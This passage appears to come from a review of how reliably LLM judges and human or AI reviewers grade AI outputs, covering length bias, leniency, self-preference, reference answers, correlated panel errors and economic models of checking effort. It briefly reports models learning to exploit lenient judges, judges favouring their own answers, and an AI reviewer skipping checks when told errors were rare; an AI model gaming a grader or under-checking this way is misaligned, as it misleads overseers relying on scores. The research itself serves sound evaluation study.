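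Length bias is harder to isolate, because longer answers may really be better. In the *Guardian* experiment, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. Zarei and colleagues then had the models rewrite their summaries to about 10% of the article's length. The longer summary still won 57% of the time, even though the average difference was only about one word. Some of the drop may reflect lost content, since the longer original summaries had room for more facts.

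Adding filler to an answer is a cleaner test of length bias, because it adds length without content. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a Llama judge favoured padded answers (+0.44 on a scale where zero means no preference), while a Claude judge slightly penalised them (−0.12). *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) used the same harmless padding for every judge and reports a verbosity-bias rate of 0.547 for the smallest and about 0.13 for the strongest. Across the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, the correlation between length difference and verdict was below 0.011.

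A simple correlation between length and score can also make a grader look biased toward longer answers. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), LLMs answered and graded exam questions. Among answers to the same question, longer ones usually scored higher, with a median rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 depending on the judge. But one model family wrote answers 2.3 times as long as the other's and scored no better on average. Longer answers to the same question most likely scored higher because they covered more of what the rubric required.

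### Leniency

A lenient judge passes outputs that it should fail. Ahmed and colleagues had 14 LLMs write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. The judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also rejected more valid feedback than any other judge.

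High overall accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose 90% of one model's feedback is valid, and the judge accepts 96% of valid feedback (its sensitivity) but rejects only 25% of invalid feedback (its specificity). The judge will be right 88.9% of the time and give the model a score of 93.9%. A second model with only 60% valid feedback would score 87.6%, so a real difference of 30 points shrinks to about six. Training a model against such a judge can teach the model to exploit this leniency, which a later section covers.

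Judges of agents that operate computers make a similar error. In *OSReward* (2026), wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one across all judges, and by about two to one for the strongest. The most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task as a success.

Automated graders are sometimes stricter than humans. This was true of the judges in SLR-Eval, the benchmark of software design reviews. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three LLM judges with human raters on seven sets of essays, dialogues and chatbot replies. All three LLMs gave lower marks on average than the raters on six of the seven sets. One possible reason is that the raters followed conventions missing from the judges' criteria.

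Automated judges also differ in how harshly they grade the same outputs. *aipsy-judge* (2026), which tests the psychological safety of chatbots, reports average scores of 4.56 from Gemini, 4.05 from GPT-5 and 3.67 from Claude. Gemini flagged far fewer failures than the other two on the safety-critical measures.

Worked examples in the prompt can make some judges stricter. *ChartJudgeBench* (2026) tests judges on code that edits charts. Four examples raised Gemini 3 Pro's specificity from 64.0% to 84.3% and GPT-5.2's from 69.6% to 82.5%. LLaVA-Critic-R1, a model trained specifically to judge, stayed at about 32%.

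### Preference for the judge's own answers

A model acting as a judge may often pick its own answers because they are better, not because it is biased. If the other answers come from a much weaker model, it should prefer its own nearly every time. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) identifies this problem in early studies of self-preference. Researchers therefore need to hold answer quality constant when testing for bias.

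Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, measured this bias by comparing answers of similar quality. Twenty models answered 100 prompts, and two other LLMs scored the answers from 0 to 10. Answers within 0.25 points of each other counted as equal. Each model then judged its own answers against equal ones from other models, seeing each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times. As a baseline, they counted how often the same judge chose a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own. The bias is the first rate minus the second.

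Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three had a bias close to zero. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured itself most, choosing its own answer in 74.1% of comparisons against a baseline of 43.4% (a bias of +0.307). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias the other way, at 19.3% against 42.2% (−0.229). A judge can score near zero without being fair. Llama-3.2-3B scored −0.001 because it almost never chose the same answer when the order of the answers was swapped, whoever had written it.

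The design depends on LLMs to decide which answers are equally good. On 1,000 answers chosen to be hard to tell apart, three human experts' groupings agreed with the method's on 79.8% of pairs. Yang and colleagues say that subtracting the baseline removes general preferences for style. But the designated answer can come from any of the other models, so the baseline mainly reflects how often the judge makes a consistent choice. A judge that prefers the style it happens to write in would still show a positive bias.

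Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, held the answer itself constant and changed the judge. Eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. For each answer,

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from its own model.

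A rank of 1 is best, so a positive value means the model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. All eight models had positive values, averaging +1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest, +2.94. Based on its reported win rate, it ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. Claude Opus 5's value of +0.97 was close to the maximum possible, because the other judges already ranked its answers at about 2.0. Qwen 3.8 27B had a value of +0.32 even though it ranked its own answer above only 18.8% of its competitors' answers.

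Showing the models' names reduced judges' average preference for their own answers by just 0.09 places. Hiding names therefore does little to prevent the bias, which probably comes from the content or style of the answers. For example, a model that makes a false claim about a treatment in its answer may later mark the same claim as correct. The preference also extends to related models. Judges ranked the two answers from their own family an average of 1.27 places higher than outside judges did, although this average includes each judge's own answer. The judges disagree in a consistent direction, but physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the results don't show whose ranking is closer to the clinical truth.

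Other experiments did not find that models favour their own output. In the *Guardian* experiment, GPT-OSS-120b both wrote and judged summaries, and it favoured its own no more than the other judges did. In Lin's exam study, each of the two model families gave slightly higher marks to the other's answers. The judges in that study had detailed scoring guides, usually with an official answer.

### What a reference answer changes

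A judge that is given a reference answer only has to compare two answers, but without one it has to recall or work out the correct answer itself. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) measured the difference with 755 questions about perovskite solar cells. The questions asked for figures such as the median efficiency of a group of devices. A program could calculate these from a database of 45,441 device records, so the correct answers did not depend on anyone's opinion.

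Six systems, all using the model Qwen3-14B, produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. Three judges graded the answers under three conditions: with the correct answer and a tolerance rule, with the material the system had retrieved, and with nothing beyond the question and the system's answer.

| Judge | Information given | Verdicts correct | Kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
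|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reference answer | 99.4% | 0.98 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 86.1% | 0.58 | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Question and answer only | 84.9% | 0.56 | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reference answer | 88.4% | 0.67 | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 67.7% | 0.23 | 30.1% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | Question and answer only | 55.2% | 0.09 | 45.7% | 41.1% |
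| Qwen3-8B | Reference answer | 85.0% | 0.62 | 17.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieved material | 70.5% | 0.25 | 25.6% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Question and answer only | 49.2% | 0.11 | 58.0% | 22.4% |

A judge that rejected every answer would have been right 79.6% of the time. Without the reference answer, Claude Opus 5.5 was only five to seven points more accurate than that, and both Qwen judges were less accurate. The retrieved material hardly helped Claude because it contained at most eight passages, far too few to check a statistic drawn from dozens or hundreds of papers.

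Repeat grading did not reveal the grading errors. When the researchers had 300 answers graded again, 99.7% of verdicts stayed the same when the grader had the reference answer, 97.7% when it had the retrieved material and 97.3% when it had neither. The overall score could also be misleading. With the retrieved material, 20.8% of answers were correct according to Claude's verdicts, close to the true 20.4%, but only because the numbers of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers were almost equal.

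The errors did not cancel out within individual systems. The best system, which could query the database, was right 52.6% of the time. Without a reference answer, Claude accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers and estimated its accuracy at 66.4%. When Claude could see the queries and their results, it accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers, because it could spot mistakes such as a query that calculated a mean instead of a median. When Qwen3-14B saw only the question and answer, it gave first place to a system that answered from memory and was right 4.2% of the time.

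Lin's study of which part of a scoring guide matters most used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. The judges were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, both cheaper than their makers' top models, at three levels of reasoning effort. Differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between judges for 0.2%. The more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave similar marks and were no more reliable.

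Lin then removed parts of the guide for 12 of the questions. Reliability here is the share of variation in scores that reflects differences between answers rather than between judges. It was 0.880 with the full guide, and 0.888 without the detailed criteria but with the official answer where one existed. Without either, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by an average of 7.4% of full marks. The judges could still separate good from bad answers to a mathematics question that they could solve themselves, but they did much worse on questions where they needed the official answer.

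These results support using a cheaper judge when a good answer key exists, but such a judge can still make many mistakes. Qwen3-8B accepted 17.0% of wrong answers about solar cells even when given the correct answer. No human marked the exam answers, so the study shows that the judges were consistent but not whether they agreed with examiners. The essays received almost the same marks whatever guidance the judges had, and without human marks there is no way to tell whether the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't distinguish them.

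A rubric without specific answers may do much less to reduce self-preference, because the judge must still decide what is true. The medical judges in Ansari's study scored accuracy, usefulness, completeness and two other broad qualities. When the researchers removed these criteria for 100 questions, average self-preference was +1.26 places, almost the same as before.

### Why panels of judges gain so little

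Combining several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each misgrade 200 of 1,000 outputs and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong on about 104 outputs. If all three misgrade the same 200, it will be wrong on 200. If they share 100 errors and make the rest independently, it will be wrong on about 131. Using nine such judges brings this down to about 101, but adding judges cannot remove the 100 shared errors.

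Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap for nine models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so the judges were classifying human-written text rather than grading AI outputs. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The number of independent votes to which the panel was equivalent is

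effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth less than 2.6 votes.

The panel of models was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when the panel was unanimous, 9.1% of its verdicts were wrong. Choosing models from different companies didn't prevent correlation, since the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families. When Kohli repeated the test with 1,000 comparisons of AI responses, the panel was worth 1.99 independent votes.

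Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on the items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. Comparing the panel with its best member also favours the single judge, because an evaluator needs human labels to know which judge is best. Without those labels, a panel offers some protection against choosing a bad judge.

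Judges that work in different ways can still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared LLM judges with Jev, a classifier that gives a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. Of the 72 errors on items with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters had disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible minority views. Still, taking the median verdict of several judges was never significantly better than using the most accurate one.

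If the judges all err in the same direction, changing the voting rule can help more than adding judges. When the 14 lenient judges of programming feedback estimated how much of a model's feedback was valid, they were off by up to 17.6%. A majority vote reduced the largest error only to 14.8%, because most judges accepted the same invalid feedback. Ahmed and colleagues then rejected any feedback that at least four of the 14 judges had marked invalid, which cut the largest error to 2.8%. Because this rule works by offsetting leniency, using it with a panel that is already too strict, like the one in SLR-Eval, would withhold even more of the credit that human reviewers would give.

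## How much checking a reviewer with limited time will do

A reviewer who has one afternoon for several hundred machine-graded outputs can't examine each one fully. Two economic theories of limited attention, Herbert Simon's from the 1950s and Christopher Sims's from around 2000, lead to different predictions about what the reviewer will skip. Both theories apply readily to grading, though neither is about it.

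### Satisficing and rational inattention

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) proposed that people satisfice: they sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory and take the first option that passes. Someone selling a house, for example, sets an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it. Economists had traditionally assumed that people compare every option and choose the best, but Simon saw no evidence that anyone does this in complex situations. In two chess positions that he tried, looking for a good move instead of the best one reduced the move sequences to examine from about 10²⁴ to fewer than 100. The idea goes back to his 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*, as Brown recounts in *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of “satisficing”* (2004).

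Simon suggested that people raise their standard for a satisfactory option when they find good options easily and lower it when good options are scarce. A satisficing reviewer might accept a machine's grade after finding one plausible reason for it, without looking for reasons against it. After a run of long and confusing transcripts, the reviewer would accept weaker reasons. Reading order would also matter, because the reviewer stops searching at the first adequate answer.

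Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, treated a person as a communication channel, like a modem, that can carry only so many bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. People have more information than they can use, so they choose what to attend to and how accurately. Their mistakes should be concentrated where they do the least harm. A grade with a 10% chance of being wrong carries 0.47 bits of uncertainty, while a grade with a 1% chance carries 0.08. If the stakes are equal, the more doubtful grade deserves more attention.

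*Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) applies this theory to choices among fixed options, which would include accepting or rejecting a grade. In this setting, people who make the best use of their limited attention still make partly random choices. A rationally inattentive reviewer would sometimes accept a wrong grade and sometimes overturn a right one, but would make these mistakes less often as their consequences became more serious.

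The two accounts differ most in how a reviewer responds to news about the grader. If an evaluator announces that the LLM judge's error rate has doubled, a rationally inattentive reviewer immediately starts checking more, whereas a satisficing reviewer changes how much they check only when the items become easier or harder to settle. Simon argued that people don't generally know how much time and effort further searching would take, so they can't weigh it against the benefit. He also allowed that people may adjust their standards sensibly over time, which would make the two accounts more similar. But a reviewer who never learns which accepted grades were wrong has little to base such adjustments on.

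Rational inattention fits some kinds of checking better than others. *Rational inattention* (Sims, 2005) distinguishes freely available information from information that takes resources to investigate. A clinical trial and a step outside to see whether it is raining may each yield one bit, but the resources they require don't depend on the number of bits. Reading a transcript that is already on the screen mainly takes attention. Rerunning an agent's code or tracing a figure to its source is investigation, which mainly takes time.

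### When another minute of checking stops paying

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a person who checks a draft written by AI, with all costs in minutes. The model also fits a reviewer who checks a machine's grades, if a wrong grade counts as the error. It uses five quantities:

- q is the probability that the grade is wrong.
- V is the number of minutes the reviewer spends checking it.
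- k is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there.
- R is the number of minutes it takes to correct an error once found.
- c is the number of minutes a missed error costs later, whoever has to deal with it.

If the grade is wrong, the chance of discovering this within V minutes is

1 − exp(−V/k).

This formula comes from search theory, which the US Navy used in the 1940s. With k = 5, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. The reviewer finds the same fraction of the remaining errors each minute, so each additional minute yields fewer errors.

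The reviewer chooses V to make the expected total cost as low as possible:

V + q[(1 − exp(−V/k))R + exp(−V/k)c].

The first term is the checking time, and the rest is the expected cost of an error, whether found or missed. One more minute of checking reduces the expected cost of errors by

[q(c − R)/k] exp(−V/k)

minutes, so the reviewer should continue as long as this is more than 1. The benefit is greatest at the start, when V = 0. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if q is above a threshold error rate,

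q0 = k/(c − R).

Above the threshold, the best checking time is

V = k ln(q/q0),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The share of all grades that are still wrong after review is the smaller of q and q0.

Suppose k = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so a missed error takes ten hours to fix. The threshold q0 is then 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the grader is wrong 10% of the time, a well-informed reviewer checks each grade for about 12.3 minutes. This reduces the number of wrong grades from 100 to about 8.5 per 1,000.

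A reviewer who believes that the error rate is only 1% checks each grade for about 0.8 minutes and leaves about 85 wrong grades, ten times as many. This reviewer seems to save about 12 minutes per grade, including time spent on corrections. But the extra missed errors later take up an average of 46 minutes per grade, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

Overestimating how common errors are does far less harm than underestimating it. A reviewer who thinks errors are ten times as common as they are loses only about seven minutes per grade.

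Some outputs are much harder to check. If an error took 50 minutes to find on average, q0 would rise to 8.5%. With a grader that was wrong 10% of the time, a well-informed reviewer would stop checking after about eight minutes and miss 85% of the errors.

### Why a better grader makes review faster but not cleaner

The table applies the formulas to graders of different quality, again with k = 5, R = 10 and c = 600. The misled reviewer believes that the error rate is a tenth of its true value.

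| True error rate | Well-informed: minutes per grade | Well-informed: grades still wrong | Misled: minutes per grade | Misled: grades still wrong |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 17.8 | 0.85% | 6.3 | 8.5% |
| 10% | 12.3 | 0.85% | 0.8 | 8.5% |
| 3% | 6.3 | 0.85% | 0 | 3% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.85% | 0 | 1% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% |

If an evaluator replaces a grader that is wrong 30% of the time with one that is wrong 3% of the time, the well-informed reviewer spends 11.5 fewer minutes checking each grade, but just as many errors remain. The reviewer stops checking when the chance of an undetected error falls to 0.85%, because another minute of checking is then no longer worthwhile. A better grader lets the reviewer reach that point sooner. It reduces the number of remaining errors only if its own error rate is below 0.85%, in which case the reviewer doesn't check its grades at all.

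An evaluator needs a lot of evidence to justify that last step. Lijo calculates that an evaluator would have to check 352 items in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%.

Making errors easier to find can save time and leave fewer wrong grades. If better evidence beside each grade halved k to 2.5 minutes, the reviewer facing a 10% error rate would need 7.9 minutes instead of 12.3, and only 0.42% of grades would still be wrong. There is some evidence that people respond this way. In experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes, participants engaged more when checking took less effort or the consequences of an error were more obvious.

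The constant 0.85% depends on strong assumptions. The reviewer has to know the error rate and care about consequences for other people. Each item can contain only one error that matters, and corrections must always be right. The reviewer also has to set the checking time in advance instead of stopping at the first error. If the reviewer can stop at the first error, slightly more errors remain with better graders: 0.60% of grades are still wrong when q is 30%, 0.77% when it is 10% and 0.84% when it is 2%. With other detection curves, the share of missed errors also varies with q. But with any curve, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate never checks for longer, or misses fewer errors, than one who knows it.

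For human reviewers, the most doubtful assumption is that k stays the same as errors become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets. Suppose a better grader reduced the error rate from 10% to 2%, but k doubled to 10 minutes because errors were rarer. The threshold would rise to 1.7%, the reviewer would check for less than two minutes, and twice as many wrong grades would remain than with the original grader.

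### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers, not people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs that gave three figures for each of three companies. Each brief was either correct or contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking every figure took nine lookups. Its prompt set the time for a lookup at three minutes and the time lost to a missed error at ten hours. A full check therefore took 27 minutes and saved time on average if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of briefs contained an error.

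When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but without the gradual increase the model predicts. In 96% of 120 reviews, it made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, it made no lookups in about three-quarters of reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of reviews, and at 10% and above it checked every line in all of them.

Partial checks would have been useful. In a separate test, one lookup caught 32% of the planted errors and three lookups caught 48%. At an error rate of 5%, one lookup would have brought the expected total time to about 23 minutes per brief, compared with 27 for a full check and 30 for no check.

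The reviewer missed many more errors when it was falsely told that they were rare. In a set of 40 briefs with a true error rate of 30%, it let no errors through when it knew the rate. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made little difference, and 17.5% of briefs still went out with errors. In 26 of the 40 reviews with that instruction, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. It corrected every error that its lookups exposed, and missed errors only where it had not looked.

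The experiment is weak evidence about people. It tested one language model, and the prompt stated the costs, so the language model may just have done the arithmetic. The experiment also couldn't test whether the share of missed errors stays constant as graders improve, because nine lookups found every error, whereas in the theoretical model a search can always miss something.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows that abrupt changes in checking can also arise in theory. In its model, workers can do a task themselves, have AI do it and check the result, or pass on the AI's work unchecked. A tiny difference in their ability to spot errors can change which option is best for them. Two reviewers with almost the same skill might therefore do very different amounts of checking, even if both act sensibly and without bias.

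### How a backlog raises the threshold

In Lijo's model, a minute of checking costs one minute. When other work is waiting, it also delays everything in the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that receives AI drafts at random times and uses warning signs, such as vague citations or missing calculations, to decide which drafts to check. The team checks a draft only if its estimated probability of containing an error is above

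θ/(κK).

Here θ is the cost of an hour of reviewing (including the delay to other work), K is the cost of a missed error, and κ is the rate at which checking finds errors. Lijo's k corresponds to 1/κ. Above the threshold, checking time again rises with the logarithm of the risk.

The average wait grows quickly as the team approaches full capacity. Other things being equal, it is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of time the team is busy. This factor is 1 when ρ is 50%, 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%.

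In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, drafts keep arriving at the same rate but more of them look risky. The team has more to check, so the average wait rises from about 0.75 to 1.76 hours. The chance of error a draft needs before anyone looks at it closely rises from 10.6% to 32.9%. By their formula, a draft with a 40% chance of containing an error would get about 40 minutes of checking before the change and six minutes after it. A draft with a 25% chance would go from about 26 minutes to none. Reviewers who ration their time sensibly therefore check each draft less closely when more drafts need checking.

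These numbers are illustrative and don't come from real teams. In the model, missed errors also return to the same team as extra work. That may not happen in AI evaluation, where a wrong grade may simply end up in a published score. However, a fixed deadline would have much the same effect as a queue, because time spent on one output can't be spent on the others. The policy also depends on good warning signs. Wrong outputs that look polished arouse little suspicion, so they are among the first to go unchecked as the threshold rises.

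### When reviewers don't bear the cost of errors

Both models assume that reviewers consider all the consequences of a missed error. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that people hired to judge AI outputs don't bear all the consequences of poor work, and their employer can't directly see how carefully they worked. Suppose only 60 of the 600 minutes in Lijo's example matter to the reviewer. The threshold becomes 5/50, or 10%, so the reviewer has no reason to check anything, even if the grader is wrong 10% of the time.

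Paying reviewers by volume adds to the problem. When an employer measures only some of people's duties, they put more effort into those duties. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) applies this result from economics to reviewing. If an evaluator counts only completed items, reviewers have a reason to complete more of them and check each one less.

*Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) models how this can change who agrees to review. The setting is academic peer review, where the reward is mostly recognition. That reward works much like payment per item because any report that looks competent earns it. Potential reviewers can decline an invitation, read the paper properly or submit a report written by AI. In the main example, the time and obligations that come with accepting reduce a reviewer's payoff by 0.08, and a fully convincing report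 adds 0.25. An AI report adds 0.25 multiplied by its plausibility, which ranges from 0 to 1, so faking a review becomes worthwhile once plausibility reaches 0.08/0.25, or 0.32.

When AI reports are below a certain level of plausibility, only the most conscientious people agree to review, and all of them read the paper. Once AI reports reach that level, everyone agrees to review, but only 12.5% read the paper. At first, these are the same people who read it before. The other 87.5%, who used to decline, now accept without reading the paper. As AI reports become even more plausible, some of the conscientious reviewers stop reading too. The editor receives plenty of reports, but they contain less information.

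Skimping is even easier when checking grades, because a reviewer who confirms a machine's grade without reading the output leaves the same record as one who checked it and agreed. The 12.5% depends on the numbers Hakobyan chose, so it isn't an estimate of how many real reviewers do the work. But the model does show that having many willing reviewers is not evidence of careful review.

Paying reviewers for correct final grades instead of volume works less well as the machine improves. If the machine is wrong 10% of the time, a reviewer who catches 90% of its errors raises accuracy from 90% to 99%. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the same diligence raises accuracy only from 99% to 99.9%, so the bonus for each correct grade has to be ten times as large to provide the same incentive. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that any payment based only on accuracy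 has to grow without limit as machine errors disappear. They build on work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of that work, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an organisation may rationally prefer a less reliable AI system because it keeps people more engaged.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in a small share of items and paying reviewers a bonus for each planted error they correct. The incentive to check then depends on how many errors the evaluator plants and how large the bonus is, not on how often the machine is wrong.

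Lijo's model gives a rough idea of how much planted errors could help. With a grader that is wrong 1% of the time, a well-informed reviewer spends 0.8 minutes per grade and leaves 0.85% of grades wrong. If the evaluator also planted errors in 5% of items, and missing one carried the same penalty as missing a real error, the reviewer would spend 9.7 minutes per item and leave only about 0.14% of the grades without planted errors wrong. The evaluator would have to pay for nearly nine extra minutes per item, and the planted errors would have to be hard to tell from real ones.

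## Shortcuts reviewers take

The models of limited attention predict how much a reviewer will check, but not how a reviewer who can't check everything decides that an output is good enough. The closest observations come from people who use AI agents to write software and were checking work they had requested. A grader in an evaluation usually knows less about the purpose of the work and doesn't have to use the result.

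Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, 12 used agents every day, and 12 worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI and then ran a laboratory study in which 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a defect that the checks didn't catch.

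### Skimming and judging by appearance

Many of the developers skimmed. Before submitting code, one looked over each function's name and inputs to check whether the function was needed. Another spot-checked that the agent hadn't overlooked important files. This kind of skimming can reveal a missing or unnecessary part, but it will miss an error inside a part that looks right.

Developers relied more on appearance when they didn't know the subject. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Another said they usually had to trust the agent about unfamiliar code libraries. Reviewers who can't tell whether code is correct can still tell whether it resembles good code, so they miss mistakes in code that looks right. The professionals who graded work for GDPval also weighed style and format,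 although these are partly what a client pays for in a slide deck. None of these studies compared plain and polished versions, or short and long versions, of the same content, so they don't show how much length or polish alone sways a human reviewer.

### Taking a plan or a passed test as proof

Several developers judged an agent's work by the plan they had agreed with it beforehand. One read the plan, objected to anything they disliked and ignored the agent's intermediate steps. This saves a lot of reading if the agent keeps to the plan, but another developer said agents sometimes go off on a tangent. A grader who accepts an agent's closing summary as a record of what it did could also miss such a departure.

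Developers also treated passed tests as proof that code was correct, because test results are easier to review than code. One argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code. That condition is hard to meet, given that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that passed SWE-bench's tests.

The laboratory study measured how many errors people miss when they take this shortcut. The instructions warned that the supplied checks covered only basic functionality, but participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

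Participants went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of these they did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In one task, the agent's code was meant to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose this, because the total should then be zero, but rerunning the example might not. Participants tested a specific risk in 40 cases. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

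One interviewed developer gave the same prompt to two agents and was more confident when their answers matched. Comparing answers helps only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes, and LLM judges on a panel make many of the same ones.

Dhanorkar and colleagues call the developers' heuristics "necessary adaptations" rather than laziness. Agents produce a lot of code, people read other people's code more slowly than their own, and every correction by the agent means reviewing the code again. The researchers at first disagreed about whether the heuristics were risky shortcuts or ways of coping. Some developers matched their effort to the stakes, which supports the second view. One approved every line that went into a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on demonstrations.

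The interviews can't show whether the shortcuts worked, because the researchers didn't check the code. The laboratory results suggest that people are poor at noticing when a shortcut has failed. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when participants fixed a silent defect and 4.12 when they missed it.

### Repeated verdicts and middle marks

Survey researchers have long studied people who must give many judgements in a row. In 1991 Jon Krosnick applied Simon's idea of satisficing to questionnaires. A careful respondent works out what the question means, recalls the relevant information, forms a judgement and picks the answer that fits it. A satisficing respondent does all of this less thoroughly, or skips the recall and judgement. Such respondents often agree with whatever the question asserts, give every item in a list much the same rating, or answer "don't know".

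Marking an output 4 on every criterion of a rubric is a shortcut, and the resulting grades may look better than careful ones. *Survey Satisficing Inflates Reliability and Validity Measures* describes an experiment that randomly assigned students and paid respondents to questionnaire formats meant to differ in difficulty. Satisficing, or answering with less than full effort, inflated the usual measures of reliability and validity. Near-identical marks make a set of criteria seem to measure one coherent quality when the reviewer has not told them apart.

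Reviewers can also repeat a grade out of habit. People searching for a target that is rarely there get used to quickly answering "nothing here". Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that many of the resulting misses were slips in responding by people who knew the target was there. A reviewer who has just passed 30 good outputs could pass a bad one in the same way.

Marks near the middle of a scale are hard to interpret because they could reflect either careless reading or an unsettled view. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a person who twice rated a chatbot reply that merely repeated the user's prompt, giving it 47 out of 100 one time and 1 the other. The researchers take the 47 as a sign that the person hadn't read the reply carefully. Someone else gave 63 and 85 to a reply that agreed with a political claim, which the researchers interpret as real engagement by a person whose view was unsettled.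 When reviewers give middling marks without reading, bad outputs score too high and good ones too low, which narrows the differences between models. These individual cases don't show how common the habit is.

### When shortcuts become more likely

Krosnick argues that people satisfice more when the task is difficult, when their ability is low and when they have little motivation. The laboratory study fits all three conditions. The share of silent defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth more effort. Skilled programmers may also spot defects with less effort, so satisficing may not fully explain the effect of ability.

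One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues admitted to accepting lower quality when rushing. Fatigue probably leads to shortcuts too. In *Old Experience Helps*, a paper on using survey methods to test LLM annotators, Li (2025) notes that people satisfice more on long or complex questions and towards the end of a questionnaire. Respondents may also favour the first or last option in a list, which is why surveys shuffle the order.

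The programmers fixed more of the silent defects as they went on, from 27.8% in the first three tasks to 51.4% in the last three. They made extra checks about as often in both rounds, but the later checks were better targeted. Between the rounds they saw how their first solutions had done, so feedback and practice may have outweighed any tiredness. They also did only six tasks, far fewer than a grader with several hundred outputs to review.

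The order of the tasks may matter too. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had just six people, so this is weak evidence that an obvious error makes people careful for a short time.

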